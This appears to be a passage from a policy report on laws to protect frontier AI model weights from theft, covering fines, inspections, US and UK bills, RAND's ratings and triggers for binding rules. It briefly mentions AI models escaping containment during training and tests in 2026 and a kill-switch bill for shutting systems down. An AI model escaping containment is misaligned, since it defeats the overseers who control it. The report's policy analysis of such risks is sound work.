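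This gives the example developer no reason to comply before an inspection. It can skimp on security until inspectors find the problem, then correct it by the deadline and pay no fine. After the deadline, continuing to skimp would lose it money, because the fine of 5 a day is about three times what it saves. The regime would therefore improve security mainly by finding and correcting faults, and its success would depend on frequent inspections and on follow-up visits to check that the developer still complied.

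Mitch and colleagues find that most existing regimes work this way and reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. A grace period is more harmful when the damage is irreversible. In the example, every month at the lower level of security adds about $200 million to the expected harm to outsiders. A regulator could charge developers for the whole period of neglect, and charge less if they report their own shortcomings before an inspection.

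#### Developers with little revenue

Percentage fines deter large companies better than small ones. If fines are capped at 3 percent of turnover, a developer with a turnover below about $19 billion could never owe as much as $573 million, so meeting the full standard would cost it more than the fine even if detection were certain. SAFE-AI's cap of 2 percent would raise that turnover threshold to almost $29 billion.

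For such companies, the regulator needs the power to halt training or sales until the developer has corrected the fault. The example developer takes in about $129 million a day, so the threat of losing even a week's business would be a strong deterrent. The law could also penalize individuals, as it does in other fields. People who deliberately mishandle US classified information or seriously violate HIPAA can go to prison. A manager who expects to leave before any theft comes to light may worry more about a personal penalty than about a fine on the company. But harsh personal penalties could encourage staff to hide mistakes, so a legislature should confine them to deliberate deception and gross neglect.

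### Keeping the rules current

Attack methods change faster than statutes. The US programme for high-risk chemical facilities had outdated cybersecurity guidance, and it lost its legal authority in 2023. Congress had only ever granted that authority for limited periods, so enforcement ended when Congress did not renew it.

A law on model weights should therefore give its regulator permanent authority and set dates for reviewing the standard. It makes sense for the statute to name the kinds of attackers that developers must stop and leave the detailed measures to the regulator, which can change them without a vote in the legislature.

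In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the regulator updates its standards using every inspection and evaluation since its last review. A testing method that one developer adopted reluctantly after a dispute becomes the minimum for all developers. The new standards take effect immediately, and developers have 60 days to revise their plans. That might be long enough to change who can approve access to weights, but a developer that had to rebuild a data centre would need much longer. The regulator could set a separate deadline for each measure and require temporary protections until then.

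Speed also conflicts with other demands on regulators. The NRC and the chemical security programme had to estimate the costs and benefits of new rules before imposing them, and the NRC publishes its drafts for comment. These steps help prevent expensive mistakes but delay the response to a new threat. An emergency rule that expired after, say, six months would let the regulator act first and complete the analysis afterwards.

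### Proposals in the United States

Khan mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that the Senate bill would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws on AI.

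A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions. For model weights, this duty would be weak on its own, because a court would decide which precautions were reasonable only after a theft. If a regulator set a standard, developers would know beforehand what was required, and a breach of the duty would be easier to prove.

The plan to override state laws is more contentious. Two days after Stan's report, a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards and to leave states free to go further. A developer can hardly protect the same weights differently in each state, so in practice it would follow the strictest rule everywhere. A single national standard is therefore convenient for developers, but if it were weak, overriding stricter state laws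 would leave the weights less secure.

The outgoing Congress's unfinished bills will expire in January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Democrats plan comprehensive AI legislation. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk.

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually allow a bill to proceed. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks weight protection has a better chance than most AI measures because nobody in Congress likes the idea of China stealing American models,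 which he treats as entirely possible but not proven. He suggests that Congress require developers to secure their weights before they train more powerful models.

The unsigned framework from November deals most directly with theft. Within six months, agencies would publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Resident federal examiners with full access to facilities and models would then check whether each developer's safeguards protected its models from theft and misuse. The penalties are less developed, and the section on them concentrates on AI for military and intelligence work. It provides for civil liability when companies knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs. A law would need to extend those penalties to commercial models, because a thief would take whichever copy was easiest to reach.

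Some developers now also support binding rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to require developers, and the companies that host or use their models, to secure the systems they control. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments before training or internal use, evaluators with "employee-like access", and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Support for such rules may weaken once a draft includes a specific security level and a fine.

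### The British committee

In Britain, a House of Commons committee called for legislation on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. AISI can test models before release only if developers cooperate.

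The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the regulator could require independent checks of developers' claims, pause dangerous training and tests, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

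If the regulator is separate from AISI, developers may speak more openly to AISI because it can't fine them, and the regulator could investigate AISI's own tests, which went wrong in July. But both bodies would need experts, who are scarce. A regulator without its own security specialists would have to rely on AISI to judge whether a developer's defences were good enough.

The committee's list covers containment during training and tests, which would address the escapes of 2026. Protecting weights from theft isn't one of the ten gaps, so the bill's drafters would have to add it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's statement twelve days later focused on an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

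### Objections to binding rules

Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to achieve the best security of the options they compare, but also to burden the industry most. For the example developer, the net cost of 573 is about 1.2 percent of turnover. A more serious worry is that the government might set the standard at the wrong level. If a theft would do outsiders only 5,000 of harm instead of 45,000, the same standard would cost the developer 573 a year to spare outsiders about 265. Developers could refuse such a wasteful rule under a voluntary scheme but not under a binding law, so the law needs a better forecast of the harm, or at least a duty to revise the level when the forecast changes.

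Mandatory regulation can also delay developers, which is a particular disadvantage if foreign rivals face no similar rules. Amodei says that Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so a leading developer can bear a delay of that length, though a compulsory one could come at a worse time. On the other hand, if a developer moves faster by skimping on security, a rival that can steal the finished model gets the full benefit of that speed.

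The standard would take a larger share of turnover from new companies. For a developer with equally valuable weights and a turnover of $2 billion, the net cost of the full standard would be 29 percent of turnover. Exempting such companies would give thieves an easy target. It would be better to lower their costs with free attack tests and staff vetting, or to let them rent space in data centres that already meet the standard.

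Established companies might welcome rules that shut out competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says he believes many of these companies' safety concerns are genuine but points out that they are also vulnerable to cheaper models with open weights. His suspicion applies more to compulsory tests before release than to rules against theft. A theft rule would impose no costs on a company that gives its weights away, since it has nothing to guard, and closed start-ups have more reason to fear one.

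Companies may also comply only on paper. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers with little say in the rules may adopt a "checklist mentality". Outcome-based standards and attack tests reduce this danger because they require a company to keep out competent intruders, not just complete its paperwork. However, the regulator then needs testers skilled enough for a failed attack to be evidence of good security.

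Finally, the regulator's own files could help thieves. SAFE-AI would collect security plans, lists of weaknesses and test results from every major developer. The chemical security programme kept similar records, and in January 2024 an intruder broke into the online system that held them. CISA, which ran the system, found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data, but warned facilities that their security plans might have been exposed. As with an industry body, the remedy is for examiners to read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions.

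## Choosing an option and the order of steps

A government has to decide how much protection it needs and how soon it could enforce that protection. It may choose different options for different parts of the problem.

### RAND's ratings

Mitch and colleagues rate four approaches to securing frontier AI. In the column on burden, "high" means that developers bear only a light one.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry | Closest of the four options |
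|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low | Mandatory regulation |
| Authorisation for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Self-regulation to a government standard |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High | Status quo, with developers acting as a group |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High | Between the status quo and a government standard |

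The table omits co-regulation, although the researchers studied it in the power industry. An industry body with compulsory membership would probably score well on compliance, but its security score would depend on who approved its standards. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the power industry's own cybersecurity rules left out some recommended practices. The table also omits the plain status quo. The approach in the bottom row already includes government standards, shared intelligence and attack tests, so developers left entirely alone would presumably do worse.

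According to the table, certification is better than self-regulation for security and compliance, and no more burdensome. But the same study elsewhere describes the burden of certification as moderate, which makes the choice less one-sided.

The ratings are judgements about how each design would work. The researchers compared US security regimes (seven according to their text, eight in their table) and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. The interviews focused on which protections developers find hardest and how the government could help, so they provide little evidence about which approach is best. Some officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

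The study had too little data on security outcomes to show which regimes work best. A "high" security rating therefore means only that a regulator could set and enforce a demanding standard, not that firms under such regulators have suffered fewer thefts.

### Seven questions

Mitch and colleagues advise governments to choose according to the purpose of the regime, the risk they see in AI, and how far they trust the market to deal with that risk. Governments also have to consider practical matters such as staff and foreign competition.

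- How much would a theft harm outsiders? If the answer is very little, the status quo is best, because the developer already has good reason to protect itself. Large external harm favours binding rules. In the example, a law requiring $1,125 million of security a year pays for itself only if a theft would do outsiders more than about $10.8 billion of harm, a little over twice the developer's own loss. For a law requiring $600 million, the figure is about $4 billion.
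- Which attacker must developers stop? A voluntary standard or an industry body may be enough against criminals and disgruntled employees, since ordinary auditors know many of the defences. Stopping a foreign state costs far more than a developer would choose to spend, and it takes secret intelligence. That favours mandatory regulation combined with government help.
- Is the standard ready to become law? Measures that experts agree on, such as those at SL2, are ready. Untested ones belong in a voluntary standard until somebody has shown that they work. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe how quickly a fixed rule can go out of date. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than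 $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update such definitions.
- How many firms would the rules cover? A government that oversees thousands needs an industry body, or must largely take firms at their word. It can inspect a dozen itself, which favours mandatory regulation.
- Can anyone verify compliance? If not, any reward for meeting the standard also rewards false claims, so the government should first pay for better audits and attack tests. If only government testers can imitate the attacker, they need a legal right to test every developer, which again favours mandatory regulation.
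- Does the state have the staff? If it doesn't, co-regulation lets it borrow the industry's experts. But Winter and Bullock point out that even the leading proposals for private regulation rely on a competent government office to supervise the private regulators.
- Could developers move abroad or lose business to foreign rivals? A country with a large market, or with infrastructure that developers can't easily replace, can regulate alone. Other countries do better to share a standard with larger markets, even if it has to be voluntary at first.

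The expected harm and the likely attackers determine how strong the protection should be. The availability of standards, verification methods and staff mostly affects how soon a government can require it. A government that expects great harm but has no inspectors should hire some rather than leave its rules unchanged.

### A country that hosts leading developers

The case for mandatory regulation is clearest in the United States. The government most fears attacks by foreign states, and a theft could damage national security as well as the developer's business. There are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, and the NSA can imitate an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

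American developers would also find it hard to leave. They depend on huge data centres, and the government can restrict exports of their models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. A developer trying to escape a security law by moving its weights overseas might therefore need the government's permission.

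The obstacles are that nobody has a settled method for reaching SL4 and that the civilian testing centre is small. Mitch and colleagues add that CISA, which also tests defences, lost some of its attack testers in early 2025. The best choice is therefore a law that requires developers to reach about SL3 soon and to be able to stop state attackers by a later date. Until then, the government could offer developers free attack tests and intelligence.

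Congress may not pass such a law soon. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties but says that divided government leaves the scope and timing uncertain. States may move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A state could require SL3 and outside audits, but it has no intelligence service, and Winter and Bullock doubt that most states could handle detailed security reports safely.

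One bill already involves the right agency, the NSA. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous abilities. Congress could add an inspection of how developers guard the weights, starting before the model is finished.

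### A country that depends on foreign developers

Britain has an excellent testing institute but little power over the companies whose models it tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the firms behind the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain has access to unreleased models only because developers agree to provide it. In IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*, Britain's AI minister says that no other country outside the United States has access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers.

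The external harm is still large, because criminals could use a model stolen in California to attack a British hospital. But British inspectors can't enter a Californian data centre, and a developer that dislikes British rules can stop selling in Britain. The US government could also use export controls to cut off British access, whatever Britain does.

If a country provides 3 percent of the example developer's $47 billion turnover, and 30 percent of those sales is profit, leaving that country would cost the developer about $423 million a year. The developer would leave rather than meet the full standard, which has a net cost of $573 million, but it would accept the moderate standry, which has a net cost of $140 million. Three such countries acting together could insist on the full standard, because leaving all of them would cost about $1,269 million. If the United States already required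 the full standard, a matching British rule would add almost nothing to the developer's costs.

This supports the advice in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) to stay as consistent as possible with American and European rules. Britain could impose binding rules on anything within its reach, including weights in British data centres, outside evaluators and AISI's own tests. For weights stored abroad, it could accept a certificate from a foreign regulator it trusts.

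Britain can also try to shape the standard that larger markets adopt. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street says AISI will first publish proposed international standards. One of the compact's aims is to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors, which could justify setting a security level for model weights. But the G20 summit is not until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and companies would have new legal duties only if governments then passed laws.

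### Starting with voluntary rules

A government could begin with a voluntary standard, later hand it to an industry body under public supervision, and finally write it into law. Developers would learn which measures work before they became mandatory, and inspectors would gain experience while mistakes were still easy to correct. The Tony Blair Institute recommended a gradual approach for Britain, starting with a narrow bill to build the state's expertise and leaving technical details to specialist bodies. Its contributors disagreed about whether to create a new regulator at once or later.

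Winter and Bullock argue more broadly for building state capacity before regulating. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it somehow. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing.

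Their preparations include mandatory reports to the government, protection for whistleblowers, more testing and new ways to hire experts. To protect model weights, they propose detailed voluntary standards and would make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. Reporting need not be a heavy burden, since they estimate that a federal rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would in effect have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

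One objection is that officials with more staff and information will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept the danger but reply that these measures give officials little power to coerce anyone, and that elected politicians can supervise them.

Winter and Bullock's argument for waiting is strongest for rules about what AI models may do, because those rules depend on abilities that nobody can predict. It is weaker for rules to prevent theft, since a developer needs strong security and careful staff whatever its next model can do. They observe that a developer with secure weights can hold back a dangerous model, but a foreign state that has copied the weights can use them as it likes. Theft therefore takes away the options they want governments to keep.

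#### Voluntary stages can last

Replacing voluntary commitments with binding rules can take years. NERC grew out of a blackout in 1965 and got legal powers 40 years later. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the British government was drafting a bill in September 2024 that would reportedly have made developers' voluntary commitments binding. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislation on frontier AI safety. Developers that have planned their data centres around a lenient standard will also have a reason to defend it.

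A bad law can last just as long, which is one reason Winter and Bullock prefer to wait. They note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it can't be relied on to correct its mistakes. The danger is greater if a weak federal law blocks stronger state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would allow states to improve on a weak federal law.

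#### The cost of waiting

The table follows the example developer for five years under three timetables. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Timetable | Expected harm to outsiders | Chance of at least one theft | Developer's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | 17,430 | 33% | 0 |
| Law requires 600 a year, starting after one year | 11,200 | 23% | 560 |
| Law requires 1,125 a year, starting after two years | 10,280 | 21% | 1,720 |

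The moderate law prevents almost 90% as much harm as the full one, partly because it starts a year earlier, and it costs the developer a third as much. Waiting for the perfect standard could lose more than it gains, and a government that adopts the moderate standard could still raise it later.

A better order is therefore to put settled measures into law early and try out the rest voluntarily. A supervised industry body isn't needed in between. Because there are only a dozen developers to oversee, setting one up might take as long as staffing a regulator. Such a body is most useful to a state that can hire enough experts to supervise inspections but not enough to carry them out.

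### Triggers for the next step

Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Britain's AI minister described a less definite condition in August 2026, saying that binding rules could follow if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, as IBTimes UK reported. That leaves open what would count as failure and who would decide.

American bills are more precise, but a precise trigger can still miss a theft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which a federal judge could halt a model that could foreseeably cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, in the near future. Only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks or escaped models would count, and outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours. However, the harm from a theft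 might not become foreseeable until long after the thief had copied the weights.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied. A shutdown order to a company also cannot stop someone else from running a stolen copy of its model.

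Better triggers for the security of weights might look like this:

| Event | What follows | Who must observe it |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer stays out of the voluntary standard for a year | The standard becomes compulsory | The agency running the scheme, with a register of large training runs |
| Attack testers reach the weights of a developer that claims to meet the standard | Compulsory inspections for every developer | Government testers, who also report to the legislature |
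| Two developers use a new measure for a year, and it withstands attack tests | The measure becomes part of the binding standard | The standards body |
| A model gains an ability that makes it a priority target for states | A higher security level, before the developer trains a successor | A public testing institute with guaranteed access |
| Somebody steals weights or comes close | Temporary emergency rules and an outside investigation | The developer, under a duty to report, and intelligence agencies |
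| Equally capable weights become free to download | Lower requirements for that model | The public testing institute |

Most of these triggers depend on legal powers that must exist from the start, such as the register, guaranteed access and the duty to report. Without them, developers would control the evidence that decides whether they face stricter rules. A government should therefore create these powers first, even if it leaves the security standard voluntary for a while.

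A theft is the worst trigger for moving from voluntary to binding rules, because it may stay secret and the damage is done by the time anyone confirms it. A fixed date is the most dependable trigger, because nobody has to detect anything. A legislature could pass a binding law that takes effect in two years and require a new vote to postpone it. Developers would then have time to prepare, and the voluntary stage would end even if legislators did nothing more.

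### Limits common to every option

None of the four options can protect weights that a developer releases openly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more models this way. According to the Society for Computers & Law, MPs heard that nobody can reliably recall a model once it has been widely copied. Open releases also reduce the value of guarding other models. If an open-weight model catches up with a closed one after a year, good security has kept the closed model's abilities from thieves for only that year.

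A government worried about published weights needs separate rules on release or use. The British committee wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. In the United States, the proposed China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, MeriTalk reports. That could protect government systems, but a criminal could still download the same model. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that restrictions on openness would need strong evidence, since open releases had so far mostly helped research and innovation. Governments should look at the evidence again now that some models can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

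A national law also doesn't cover developers in other countries, and thieves can target those with weak security. Governments could agree on a common standard, but each would hesitate to let foreign inspectors into the data centres that hold its best models. They might start by warning one another about attempted thefts and accepting audits by a few trusted countries.

Finally, no current standard stops the most capable states from stealing a model they badly want. RAND estimated in 2024 that the missing defences might take five years, or until about 2029. Meanwhile, weaker attackers are improving. According to IBTimes UK, the British prime minister told MPs that the country's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

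Until those defences exist, a government can only reduce what there is to steal. It can require developers to keep fewer copies and to isolate models they aren't offering to customers. If the theft of a model would be intolerable, the government can also forbid the developer to train it until the developer can protect the weights. A regulator could impose that ban only if the legislature had given it power over training as well as security.
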